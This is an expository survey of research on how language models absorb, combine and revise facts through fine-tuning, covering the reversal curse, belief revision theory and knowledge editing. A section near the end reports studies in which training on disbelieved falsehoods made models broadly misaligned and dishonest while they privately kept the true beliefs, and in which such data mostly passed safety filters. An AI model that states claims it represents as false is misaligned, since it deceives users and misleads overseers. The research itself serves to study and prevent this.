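Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, prove that the toy model's failures also occur in more realistic models. They start with a model that gives each name a fixed vector and scores name y after name x as xᵀΘy, where Θ is a matrix of trained weights. If each vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, each entry of Θ is the weight for one ordered pair of names, as in the toy model.

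They then use random vectors, which overlap slightly. If the vectors are long enough, training can make the loss on "A → B" as small as we like while the loss on the reverse stays large. This is true even when the training data includes many other pairs in both directions. The model could in principle learn from those pairs that the relation is reversible, but with gradient descent it doesn't.

Their main results are for a one-layer transformer. As training continues, the probability of the correct answer approaches 1 in the trained direction but never rises above 1/M in the other, where M is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. In that other direction, the model does no better than a random guess. A model that has learned "A → B" and "B → C" separately also gives C a probability of at most 1/M when it has to go directly from A to C.

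The proofs assume that every name is a single token and that the weights start at or near zero, which isn't true when someone fine-tunes an already trained model. To check whether a deeper model has the same problem, Zhu and colleagues trained a 24-layer transformer from scratch on 140 pairs of names in both directions and 60 in only one. The model learned its training data almost perfectly, but did no better than chance on the missing direction of the 60 pairs.

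A loss that treats both directions alike might teach a model to ignore word order, which carries information the model needs. Zhu and colleagues warn that a model trained this way on "John is tall" might also learn to write "tall is John".

Models trained with other objectives can give different results, which supports the idea that the loss is at fault. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared Llama with GLM, whose training includes filling in blanks in the middle of a text. On one reversal task, GLM was right about 80% of the time and Llama was never right. To fill in a blank, a model often has to predict an earlier name from a later one. But GLM also lets tokens draw on later tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective.

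### What shared weights can add

A real network has far fewer weights than there are possible pairs of names, so facts share weights, and training on one fact also affects others. This sharing lets models learn some consequences that the toy model, with its separate weight for each pair, can't learn.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, studied a case in which the training data gives a consequence for some people but not for others. For example, it might contain these three facts:

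- Alice lives in Paris.
- Alice speaks French.
- Raul lives in Paris.

The question is whether the model will infer that Raul speaks French. The researchers trained two small one-layer models. One used a single matrix to turn names into answers, and the other used the product of two matrices, as a real transformer does. The two models can represent exactly the same functions, and both fitted their training data perfectly, but only the model with two matrices also learned the consequences missing from that data.

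A small example shows why. Put the scores in a table, with a 1 for each fact in the training data and an unknown x for the missing one:

| | Paris | French |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | x |

Many solutions fit the training data, and gradient descent tends towards a particular one. Huang and colleagues prove that, with a single matrix, it tends towards the solution with the smallest sum of squares. For this table, that sum is 3 + x², which is smallest when x = 0, so the model learns nothing about Raul's language. With two matrices, gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure that tends to be lower for matrices whose rows repeat the same pattern. The square of the nuclear norm is 3 + x² + 2|x − 1|, which is smallest when x = 1. Raul's row then matches Alice's, and the model infers that he speaks French.

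This calculation works just as well for meaningless associations, because it isn't logical inference. If Alice programs in Java, the model predicts that Raul does too. Huang and colleagues see this as a shared cause of useful generalisation and hallucination.

They tested the idea on five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The training data gave the city of every invented person, but the language of only 20% of them. The researchers then ranked ten possible answers by probability and recorded the position of the correct one, counting from 0. For real pairs of cities and languages, the average position was between 0.00 and 0.13, so the models were nearly always right. For arbitrary pairs, such as a profession and a colour, it ranged from 0.15 to 4.55.

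Some of those results for arbitrary pairs are weak. Five of the ten candidates were colours, so a model that had learned only that the answer must be a colour would average 2, and several of the scores are close to that. The models clearly learned some arbitrary associations, but much less reliably than ones they knew from earlier training.

### Reversal with shared weights

Sharing weights doesn't fix the reversal curse by itself. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, prove that the model with two matrices still fails if its data gives facts in only one direction. In Raul's case, Paris links him to Alice, but data that only uses Alice's name to predict Bob's contains no pattern that starts from Bob's name.

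Ma and colleagues supply that pattern with statements that map a name to itself, an idea that other researchers had introduced for two-hop questions. In theory, this is enough to make the one-layer model reverse its facts. To test it in practice, they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 100 invented married couples, using three kinds of question and answer:

- The name of Alice's husband is Bob (repeated six times).
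- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

The model then correctly answered about half of questions like "The wife of Bob is?", compared with almost none after training on the husbands alone.

The result depends heavily on the details of the data and training. When the researchers replaced the second statement with "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned to reverse the facts. Accuracy was close to 100% when each name was a one-token number, but only 10% for names of three tokens. It also rose from 12% to 55% and then fell again as they varied the strength of the penalty on large weights. The model also often took a shortcut, answering that the wife of Bob is Bob.

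Ma and colleagues note that their extra statements add no information, since the wife of Alice's husband is Alice by definition. But if the model represents "Alice's husband" as Bob, training on the second statement is almost the same as training on "The wife of Bob is Alice", which is very close to the test. This would explain why the wording matters so much.

### The same facts in a prompt and in training

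Lampinen and colleagues made the most direct comparison between a model's ability to reason and what it learns from fine-tuning. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same documents either through fine-tuning or in its prompt. For the largest sets, they put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, because the sets were repetitive and the model handled very long prompts poorly. They scored the model by checking which of several answers it assigned the highest probability.

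They used four sets of documents:

- **Celebrities.** They reused Berglund and colleagues' invented people.
- **Simple reversals.** The documents made 100 comparisons between nonsense things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The test was whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp.
- **Syllogisms.** Each of 69 examples gave two premises, and the model had to pick the conclusion that followed from them.
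- **A nonsense world.** The researchers took 110 real categories of animals and objects, replaced the words with invented ones, and wrote 2,200 short articles about them. Dogs became "gruds", for example, and mammals became "abmes".

Before seeing the documents, the model scored close to chance on the first three sets, so it couldn't guess the answers from the wording. The table summarises the later results, and its last column describes a third method, in which the researchers added inferences to the training data.

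| Test | Plain fine-tuning | Documents in the prompt | Fine-tuning with added inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities, reversed | Near zero | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| Simple reversals | Weakest | Somewhat better | Best |
| Syllogisms | Above chance | Much better | Best overall |
| Nonsense world, reversals and syllogisms | Above chance on reversals | Better | Often better than the prompt |

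The near-zero score for celebrities is worse than guessing. After fine-tuning, the model always favored the names that had ended a training sentence, whatever the question. The toy model has the same bias because training raises the scores of the words it had to predict.

The above-chance score on syllogisms doesn't necessarily mean that fine-tuning taught the model any logic. If "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" are in the training data, word association could make "All X include Z" more probable, and that conclusion happens to be valid. For most forms of syllogism, such associations lead to wrong answers.

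In the nonsense world, the reversal curse did not fully hold. Fine-tuning on "birds include eagles" gave the model some ability to answer that eagles are a type of bird, perhaps because it could also infer this from other sentences, such as one about eagles having wings. Connected facts may therefore be easier to use than isolated ones. When the training data stated only which larger category a category belonged to, the model was poor at inferring anything else about the smaller one. Putting the documents in the prompt barely helped.

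The researchers used a language model to produce the added inferences. They gave it single sentences to reword and reverse. They also gave it the whole set of documents and asked it to work out everything that followed from one of them. They then fine-tuned Gemini on the original documents and the generated text together.

Splitting the enlarged documents into separate sentences made this work better. When a document states a fact and then restates it, the first version makes the second easy to predict. The loss and gradient on the second version are then small, so the model learns little from it unless the two versions are separate training examples.

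Gemini could evidently reverse a sentence about a celebrity, since it did so almost perfectly when the sentence was in its prompt, but plain fine-tuning never made it do this. The loss depended only on how well the model predicted the original sentence, which it could do without considering what else must be true. When inferences were added to the training data, a language model had already done the reasoning, and fine-tuning gave Gemini the conclusions as more facts to recall. A good score after such training therefore doesn't show that the model has become better at inference.

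The experiments used only two models, both from the Gemini 1.5 family. On some tests, including syllogisms, the smaller one did worse with the documents in its prompt than after plain fine-tuning, so the advantage of a prompt depends on how well a model can reason. The nonsense words may also have hidden some of that advantage, because accuracy with the facts in the prompt fell considerably when Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense.

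### Text that makes a model use a fact

Adding a fact's consequences to the training data is one way to make a model learn them. Another is to write the training text so that the model needs the fact to predict something else. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, compared two ways of presenting invented facts about countries, their capitals and the animals the capitals are famous for.

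The first kind of text stated each fact outright, in ten wordings. The second kind split each fact across statements. If the fact were that Paris is the capital of France, a passage might say that London is coloured red, Paris green and Rome blue, and then that the capital of France is coloured green. The colours changed from one passage to the next.

After training, Llama 3 8B could answer direct questions perfectly with either kind of text. Its other scores were very different.

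| Question type | Facts stated outright | Facts implied |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Reversed | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Indirect (such as which of two cities' animals runs faster) | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| Two-hop | 38.8% | 92.5% |

The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 did no better on two-hop questions, with 35.0% after plain statements and 91.2% after the implied version.

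Zhang and colleagues argue that a model trained on plain statements learns which words occur together. It can predict "Paris" after "The capital city of France is" by associating it with "capital" and "France", without representing how the three are related. To test this, they compared the probability of the capital after "is" and after "is not". The two probabilities were nearly equal after training on plain statements, but after training on implied facts, the capital was much more probable after "is".

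The two kinds of knowledge also seem to depend on different layers, so the researchers could test whether quick memorisation prevents further learning. They trained a model on plain statements, reset the upper two-thirds of its layers to their original weights, and trained it again on the same text. The reset raised the loss, so the lower layers could learn from the text again. Llama 3 8B's two-hop score rose from 38.8% to 51.2% without any new information. This fits the toy model, where the gradient disappears once the model can state the fact.

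But the distinction between word association and real knowledge may not be the whole explanation. To predict "green" at the end of the passage about colours, a model has to work out that the capital of France is Paris, then find the colour of Paris. This is a two-hop problem with Paris as the bridge entity, so the implied version gives the model practice at the skill that the two-hop questions test. Under either explanation, the model learns to use the fact because it can't predict the text without using it.

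The experiment also used only 20 pairs of facts. The 52.5% score on reversed questions after training on plain statements is far above the near-zero scores that Berglund and colleagues found, possibly because each city was the answer to another fact in the training data, so the model had practice producing its name. The five worked examples in each test prompt may also have helped.

The approach also works on real facts, though the benefit is smaller. On multi-step questions about recent facts from the MQuAKE benchmark, Llama 3 8B scored 27.4% before training on those facts, 61.3% after training on plain statements of them, and 74.6% after training on implied ones. Zhang and colleagues made the implied versions from templates, which requires knowing exactly which fact each sentence expresses. Rewriting ordinary text this way would be harder.

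Varied wording can also help with a more basic problem, which is that models can memorize a text but fail to answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people, then fine-tuned them on questions about half of those people. The models could complete the biographies with over 99% accuracy, yet answered almost none of the questions about the other half, even when a model had seen each person 1,350 times. Adding restatements to the original training data fixed much of the problem. Models that already know a lot of language, such as those in most fine-tuning experiments, usually don't fail this badly.

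### Inferring what no document states

Models can sometimes infer facts that their training text doesn't state. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and a place called "City 50337". One training example gave its distance from Sydney as 16,900 km. No document stated its location, and every known city in the data was at least 2,000 km away. When the researchers asked for the real name of such a city, the model was right 56% of the time on average. When they asked it to pick the local food from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries, it gave the correct one an average probability of 57%. It did this without a chain of thought.

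Other tasks gave similar results. Models trained on inputs and outputs of simple functions, such as x + 14, could often write the function in Python. Some could tell from individual coin flips whether a coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time, although they weren't accurate in absolute terms. *Connecting the Dots* also reports that models could work out a function's input from its output after training only in the other direction. The researchers suggest that the models avoid the reversal curse here because the functions are simple and the models could already invert them. Models have no similar rule for working out who an invented person is married to.

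In these experiments, fine-tuning worked better than putting the examples in the prompt, the opposite of what Lampinen and colleagues found. But the tasks were very different. To identify City 50337, a model has to combine many noisy measurements, whereas a reversal or a syllogism needs only the information in one or two sentences. Fine-tuning used about 5,000 measurements per city, while the prompts held at most 200 examples and the model had to answer without writing out its reasoning.

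These inferences probably succeed because of the training signal. A model that treats City 50337 as Paris can use what it already knows about Paris's location, which lowers its loss on thousands of training examples at once. Memorising each distance separately would take many more changes to the weights. By contrast, knowing that Bob's wife is Alice doesn't help a model predict "Bob" in "Alice's husband is Bob". This explanation remains a hypothesis because *Connecting the Dots* doesn't look inside the models, but it also fits the success of Zhang and colleagues' implied facts.

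*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites earlier findings that models can describe a behaviour that their training only demonstrated. In those studies too, many training examples share one simple pattern.

Models do not always generalise from a pattern shared by their training examples. In Mehri and Schütze's experiment with animal emblems, every model learned all of its training examples perfectly, but some patterns did not carry over well to new subjects. A model could reach the same low loss by memorising a list or by building on what it knew, and what it has learned before affects which it does. This may also be why Llama 3 8B could sometimes combine a new fact about an invented person with a familiar one about Scala, which the toy model could never do.

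The successes in *Connecting the Dots* were also unreliable. Models struggled with more complicated functions, and they beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points when they had to combine two functions they had learned. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where both were tested, which suggests that newer models may infer more from scattered evidence. However, the researchers built each dataset around a few hidden facts, with thousands of examples pointing to each. In ordinary training data, the evidence for an unstated fact is usually much thinner and mixed with a lot of unrelated text.

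## What happens to a model's other beliefs when it is taught a new fact?

The fine-tuning loss doesn't measure whether a new sentence is consistent with the other claims the model would output. Models often retain older claims that conflict with a new fact, and the effect on related claims is hard to predict. A model's "belief" here means a claim represented as true in its answers or its hidden states, and the two can differ.

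### A small contradiction

Suppose someone believes two things about Lena Hart:

- Hart is a citizen of Norway (p).
- If Hart is a citizen of Norway, she can vote in Norway's general elections (if p then q).

This person then learns that Hart can't vote there (not-q). The three claims can't all be true, but it isn't obvious which one is false. Hart may not be a citizen after all, or the rule may have exceptions, for example if she is only 16. There are four possible cases:

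| Citizen (p) | Can vote (q) | Does the rule hold? | Fits the news? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |
| No | No | Yes | Yes |

The original beliefs allowed only the first row. The news leaves the second row, where Hart is a citizen and the rule fails, and the fourth, where the rule holds and she isn't a citizen. Logic alone gives no reason to prefer either, so a cautious person might hold neither belief until there is more evidence, such as Hart's age.

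Comparing the news with each old belief separately would not reveal the problem, because any two of the three claims are compatible and the conflict appears only when all three are combined. Someone with 1,000 beliefs has about 500,000 pairs of them, but a conflict could lie in any of about 10³⁰¹ groups. Adding a sentence to a list is a local change that takes one step however long the list is, but keeping the list consistent is a global task because the new sentence may conflict with any combination of the others.

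### The theory of belief revision

Philosophers and computer scientists have studied this problem as a subject of its own since the 1980s. The dominant theory is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, AGM represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that contains everything its members entail. There are two ways to add a new sentence p:

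- **Expansion**, written K + p, adds p and whatever follows from it, and removes nothing.
- **Revision**, written K \* p, adds p and also removes enough old beliefs to keep the set consistent.

The theory builds revision out of two simpler steps:

K \* p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Here ÷ stands for contraction, which removes just enough from K that it no longer entails the sentence to the right of the ÷, in this case the negation of p. To accept that Hart can't vote, a person first stops believing that she can, which means giving up either the belief that she is a citizen or the rule. The person then adds the new belief that she can't vote.

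AGM sets out conditions that any reasonable revision should meet. Two of the most important are Success, which requires the revised set to include the new sentence, and Consistency, which requires the revised set to be free of contradictions unless the new sentence is itself contradictory. These conditions don't determine which old belief should go, so the theory also uses a ranking called epistemic entrenchment, which places beliefs with more explanatory power above others. A law of nature would normally rank above a single observation. If the voting rule ranks above Hart's citizenship, the person concludes that Hart isn't Norwegian.

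Two people with the same beliefs can reasonably respond differently to the same news. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy for the steel industry and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently, while Bob believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When they learn that the party opposes it, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to. Similarly, two language models that give identical answers before an update could both be right to give different ones afterwards.

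Plain fine-tuning usually meets the Success condition, since the model states the new fact. But it often fails to add the fact's consequences, and it has no step for finding old beliefs to remove.

Success is also the most controversial condition. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of the field, reports the criticism that AGM assumes complete deference to new information. Later theories allow a person to reject a new claim. In one, screened revision, some core beliefs cannot change, and the person accepts a new claim only if it is consistent with them. Fine-tuning does not check new claims against a model's existing beliefs in this way.

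### How hard is it to check for consistency?

A set of claims is consistent if there is at least one way they could all be true. In propositional logic, where each basic claim is either true or false, checking this is called the satisfiability problem. A set of n basic claims has 2ⁿ possible combinations of true and false, or about 10³⁰ for 100 claims. The problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is quick to check, and that an efficient method of finding solutions would also efficiently solve many other hard problems. No known algorithm is efficient in every case.

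Revision is probably harder still. Eiter and Gottlob (1993) proved in *The Complexity of Nested Counterfactuals and Iterated Knowledge Base Revisions* that answering questions about what would be true after a sequence of revisions is Π₂ᵖ-complete. Most researchers believe that such problems are harder than those in NP.

These intractability results describe how the work of drawing consequences grows in the worst case, on the hardest inputs. They don't explain why a model fails to get from Lena Hart to the prime minister of Japan, because that question involves only two facts, and even the whole truth table for Hart's voting rights has only four rows.

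The claims are also simple rules with a single conclusion, such as "if p then q", which makes this a special case of the satisfiability problem called Horn satisfiability. A program can solve it by starting from the known facts and applying the rules until they produce nothing new, and the time this takes grows only in proportion to the length of the list. Modern programs also solve many large practical problems outside this special case.

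The best evidence against the explanation is that models do much better when the two facts are in the prompt than when they are in the weights, even though the logical problem is the same. Complexity theory does give a reason not to expect any training method to guarantee consistency across everything a large model can state.

### What should an edited model believe?

To test knowledge editing, researchers need to specify the right answers after the edit. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) that researchers often can't, because model editing has inherited the unsolved problems of belief revision. They describe 12 difficulties, several of which concern what would count as success.

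Some new facts leave several possibilities open. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, they might both be American, both Canadian or both from somewhere else. There is no agreed method for deciding how probable each possibility should be. Ordinary edits can raise the same problem. If a model is taught that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, it isn't clear where the model should now say he lives.

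Other edits would change so much that nobody could list all the consequences. If the moon were made of cheese, the histories of the solar system and the Apollo missions would be different. These edits are the best test of whether a method can change a model's core beliefs, but also the hardest to score.

A typical request to edit a model's beliefs consists of a prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in", and an answer, "London", with no source or evidence. A person told this would ask who said so. Hase and colleagues point out that developers want two incompatible things. A model should accept any correction from a trusted developer but resist false claims from an untrustworthy user, and the standard tests don't distinguish between these cases.

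A language model learns from text by millions of people who disagree with one another, so some researchers regard it as a simulator of many authors rather than a single agent with its own views. If they are right, an edit might change what the model writes in the voice of one kind of author but not another. Later training for truthfulness pushes models towards a single view, but nobody knows how far.

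These arguments show that some test questions have no correct answer, but many others do. If Hart is a citizen of Japan, the head of her country's government is Japan's prime minister. An unclear standard therefore can't explain the failures on two-hop questions like this one. The arguments are stronger against tests of looser consequences, such as whether a newly discovered vertebrate is likely to be venomous.

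### A standard to measure against

Hase and colleagues also built a dataset in which the right answer is always known. They used people, places and relations from Wikidata, a public database, to generate 204 million tokens of simple sentences. Some properties depended on others. For example, where a person studied affected how likely they were to have each occupation.

They then calculated what an ideal reasoner would believe, using Bayesian probability. To find the probability that a person has a given occupation, the reasoner considers every place where the person might have studied:

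p(occupation) = Σ p(occupation | school) × p(school)

Suppose a reasoner learns that a film producer studied at a different school from the one it had believed, and is now 95% sure of the new school. Suppose also that 60% of people from the new school become politicians, compared with 10% from the old one. The probability that this person is a politician is then 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 58%. Learning about the school should therefore change the reasoner's most likely answer about the person's occupation.

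The researchers trained a small transformer with 83 million parameters on the sentences until it had memorised over 90% of the 100,000 true facts. They then edited facts one at a time, using a rank-one adapter. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model agreed with the ideal reasoner on a second, dependent question whose answer the edit should have changed.

| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
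|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| The dependent fact about the same subject | 97% | 1% |
| The same relation for another subject | 91% | 90% |
| The dependent relation for another subject | 98% | 98% |

The edit had almost no effect beyond the edited sentence. After the model was taught that a writer had attended a different university, it didn't even give a high probability to the statement that this new sentence "is true".

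The model was tiny by current standards, and it had memorised sentences containing "and", "or" and "not" without appearing to learn what those words meant. Hase and colleagues accept that a larger model might do better. Larger models appear to be better at updating on evidence in a prompt. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested models from five families that had not been trained to follow instructions, and found that the larger and more capable ones updated their probabilities more closely in line with Bayes' theorem.

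Hase and colleagues suggest why changing a model's weights might work differently from putting new information in its prompt. A model is originally trained on a fixed body of text, so it never has to revise what it has stored in response to news. But predicting the next word of a document often does depend on what the document has just stated. Training may therefore teach a model to update on its prompt without teaching it how a change to one stored fact should affect the others. The researchers note, however, that models sometimes learn more from the sources in their fine-tuning data that are more useful for predicting later text.

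### Learning, forgetting and replacing a fact

Davidson and colleagues followed the same facts through three phases of training. They invented 150 facts, 25 in each of six categories such as medicine, politics and religion, and wrote ten training sentences for each. One fact was that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained two sizes of Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2, ranging from 3 to 14 billion parameters, and adjusted all the weights instead of adding adapters.

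1. **Acquisition.** The models trained on the sentences about the invented facts.
2. **Continual learning.** The models trained on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia.
3. **Updating.** In a separate run from the end of acquisition, the models trained on the original sentences with a new answer in place of the old one.

The researchers repeatedly tested whether each model could supply the right answer, confirm it and reject a wrong one. They prompted the models to reason in writing before answering. To allow for any tendency to agree with whatever the question suggested, they asked both whether an answer was correct and whether it was incorrect.

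Every model acquired recognition first. The gap usually closed with more training, and it closed faster in larger models, but the smallest Phi-4 model still had a gap at the end. The training loss fell smoothly throughout, so a developer couldn't tell from the loss alone which abilities the model had acquired.

Recognition also lasted longer. When the models moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to state the invented ones collapsed. Their ability to recognise them declined more gradually and levelled off well above where it had been before the models trained on the invented facts, especially in larger models and those that had trained on them for longer.

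After the update, the models gave only the new answer but still confirmed the old one when asked about it, which Davidson and colleagues call a "multi-verse" state. No training sentence had denied the old answer. In belief revision terms, the training was closer to expansion, which adds a belief without removing those that conflict with it, than to revision.

A disease can have two cures, so accepting both answers isn't always a contradiction. The wording "the cure" in the test questions implies that there is only one, but the training sentences don't state that the new cure replaced the old one. The result would be stronger for facts that allow only one answer, such as a person's place of birth.

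Davidson and colleagues avoided this problem by testing commercial models on the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly ranking of songs in the United States in which only one song can hold each rank in a given week. They asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models whether a song had held a particular rank in a particular week. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held that rank a week earlier or later than at rejecting another song from the top ten. This difference faded as the time between the two weeks approached five weeks.

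This may reflect the same failure to discard old answers, or simple confusion about dates. If old answers were the cause, we would expect most mistakes to be about earlier weeks. GPT 5.4's mistakes did tend to be about earlier weeks, but Gemini 3 Flash's were split about equally between earlier and later weeks.

### Is judging harder than recalling?

In the first two phases of this experiment, the models could recognise facts that they could not state. This means that their weakness is more complicated than being able to recall facts but not judge them.

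One reason is that a model can confirm the cure by choosing between "true" and "false", but to name it, the model has to produce every token of an unfamiliar word in the right order. If the word has five tokens and the model gets each one right with probability 0.8, it produces the whole word only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the time.

The researchers also asked whether Hoibalbali cures malaria, and training on the invented facts barely changed how well the models answered such questions. So the models had learned which cure goes with which disease, rather than just answering yes to any familiar name. This also explains the multi-verse state, since both the old and new answers had appeared with the same disease.

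A model's answers to separate questions can also conflict, even when it is usually right. Suppose two people disagree about the score of a basketball game from 2013, and one of them is right. Davidson and colleagues use GPT 5.4's accuracy on such games to calculate how it would answer if asked about each score separately. It would accept only the correct score in 70% of cases, only the wrong score in 2%, both in 10%, and neither in 18%. The calculation treats the two answers as independent, which they may not be. More reasoning effort didn't meaningfully improve the model's overall accuracy, but it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept statements, whether right or wrong.

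Matching a claim against remembered training text is easier than recall. Noticing that two remembered claims conflict and working out which to drop is much harder, and a model can fail at this even when its recall is perfect.

### How far a change spreads

The experiments described so far test consequences with definite answers, but researchers have also measured smaller shifts in loosely related beliefs. An independent researcher used synthetic document fine-tuning to teach Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters three false claims: that bakers should follow certain wrong instructions for cakes, that astronomers had discovered a new dwarf planet in 2024, and that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where you are.

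The researcher trained a linear probe on the model's hidden states to estimate how likely the model considers a statement to be true. For each claim, the probe scored 20 statements that should become more likely if the claim were true, and 20 negations of such statements. For example, the discovery of a new dwarf planet makes it more likely that schools have updated their science lessons. The table shows the average change in the probe's estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1.

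| False claim | Model | The claim itself | Related statements | Negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake baking | 3B | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| Cake baking | 8B | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Dwarf planet | 3B | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0.00 |
| Dwarf planet | 8B | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Mathematics | 3B | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| Mathematics | 8B | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

The smaller model's related beliefs moved in the expected direction for all three claims, but some of its beliefs about unrelated subjects also moved when they should have stayed the same. Some of its apparent inferences may therefore have been part of a general shift in its beliefs. The larger model's unrelated beliefs mostly stayed the same, but its related beliefs rose clearly for only one of the three claims. The dwarf planet claim is little evidence either way, because the models already rated it as likely before training.

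Among the related statements, a model's ratings tended to shift the most for those it had rated as almost certainly true or false. Under the AGM theory of belief revision, the most entrenched beliefs should change last, although a high probability isn't quite the same as entrenchment.

After training on false claims, the probe also separated obvious truths from obvious falsehoods less clearly. In the larger model, the average difference between its scores for the two fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on ordinary conversations did not reduce the difference, but training on correct mathematical reasoning reduced it to 0.75. Some of the reduction may therefore come from training on an unusual kind of text, whether or not the text is true.

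*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a 2026 workshop paper, compares training on conversations with training on documents. After training on conversations in which people expressed liberal or conservative opinions, the models' own answers changed less on questions further from the training topics, though their results on a separate test of gender bias did change. Training on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and excessive medical diagnosis changed the models' attitudes on direct questions about these topics, but not their answers to loosely related questions or their behaviour in later tasks.

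This appears to conflict with the results of Slocum and colleagues, whose models used false baking temperatures when writing code for an oven. But an oven program has to contain a temperature, whereas facts about factory farming don't imply any particular behaviour unless the model also gives weight to animal welfare. Conversations full of opinions teach that attitude directly, which may be why they had a wider effect.

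### Training a model against what it believes

A conflict between a new fact and an old belief can also affect behaviour unrelated to either. Earlier research showed that fine-tuning a model on harmful material in one narrow field, such as bad medical advice, can make it broadly misaligned, meaning it gives harmful or deceptive answers on many other subjects. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless falsehoods can have the same effect if the model doesn't believe them.

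They first fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, an open model released in April 2026, on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness. For the location of the Eiffel Tower, a mildly wrong answer was Madrid, and an extremely wrong one was that it floats in the Gulf of Mexico. They then asked the fine-tuned models open-ended questions on unrelated subjects. Among models trained on mathematics, the share of misaligned answers was 4% at the lowest level of wrongness and over 60% at the highest. In all four fields, misalignment was greater when the original model had found the training answers less believable.

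The fine-tuned models learned to give wrong answers but kept the beliefs those answers contradicted. They answered incorrectly in their own words, but on multiple-choice questions they still assigned more probability to the correct option.

The second experiment was closer to an ordinary update. The researchers chose 12 facts that the model firmly believed, such as the result of Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, and trained a separate model on the opposite of each. They used a linear probe to measure how much of the original belief remained:

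surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false ones) / spread of scores on unrelated prompts

All the models stated the false version. Models that retained more belief in the true version were more misaligned, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.77 on two sets of test questions.

The way the researchers produced the training answers affected how much misalignment fine-tuning caused. For one version, they instructed a model to answer questions incorrectly on the basis of the false claim and never to admit that it was false. For the other, they described a coherent world in which the claim was true, along with its consequences, and told the model that it knew this was true. They then fine-tuned on only the questions and answers, without these instructions. The second version caused less misalignment on 11 of the 12 facts. In most cases it also led the fine-tuned model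 to represent the false claim as more true than the real fact.

Two filters, a safety classifier and a language model acting as a judge, each flagged at most about 2% of the false answers but 76–99% of openly harmful training data.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that the misalignment comes from the inconsistency between what the model states and what it represents as true. The training answers may instead have taught the model to play a liar. A model instructed to answer incorrectly may write slightly differently, and a simple classifier could tell the two sets of answers apart by their wording. A model might also infer dishonesty from the content alone, since an assistant that places the Eiffel Tower in the sea is more likely to be lying than mistaken. The researchers did find that the models had shifted towards traits such as dishonesty and overconfidence. On this account, it matters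 that the model's original beliefs survive, because a model can learn to lie only by stating things it still takes to be false.

The experiments used only LoRA on question-and-answer data, with Qwen and Gemma models, and did not include synthetic document fine-tuning. They also left out facts from after the original training data ended, which make up many real updates. The risk may be smaller for these facts because the model has no firm belief that they would contradict.

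## Does ordinary training favour true claims over false ones?

Models learn many true claims from ordinary text, even though the loss doesn't measure truth. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tried to overturn facts that their model firmly believed, and the model had learned those facts from text that also contains mistakes, jokes and lies.

One explanation is that true claims are often easier to predict than false ones. Many writers repeat the same true claim, while careless mistakes differ from one another, and true claims tend to agree with other claims in the same text. If so, training favours truth only as a side effect, and the preference should vanish when a false claim is just as easy to predict.

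### What the loss rewards when texts disagree

Suppose half of the training texts give the right answer to a question, the other half give one particular wrong answer, and nothing else in a text indicates which it will be. If a model gives the right answer probability p and the wrong one 1 − p, its average loss is:

L = −½ log p − ½ log(1 − p)

The loss is lowest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.69. It rises to 1.20 if the model gives a probability of 0.9 to either the true claim or the false one. A model that fits these texts perfectly therefore gives both claims the same probability.

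Real networks don't fit their data perfectly, and this could give truth an advantage. One rule of algebra predicts the right answers to thousands of problems, whereas a model has to memorise each careless mistake separately. But a false rule that someone applies every time may be as easy to learn as a true one. Krestnikov (2026) trained small transformers from scratch to compare careless mistakes with consistently applied false rules in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*.

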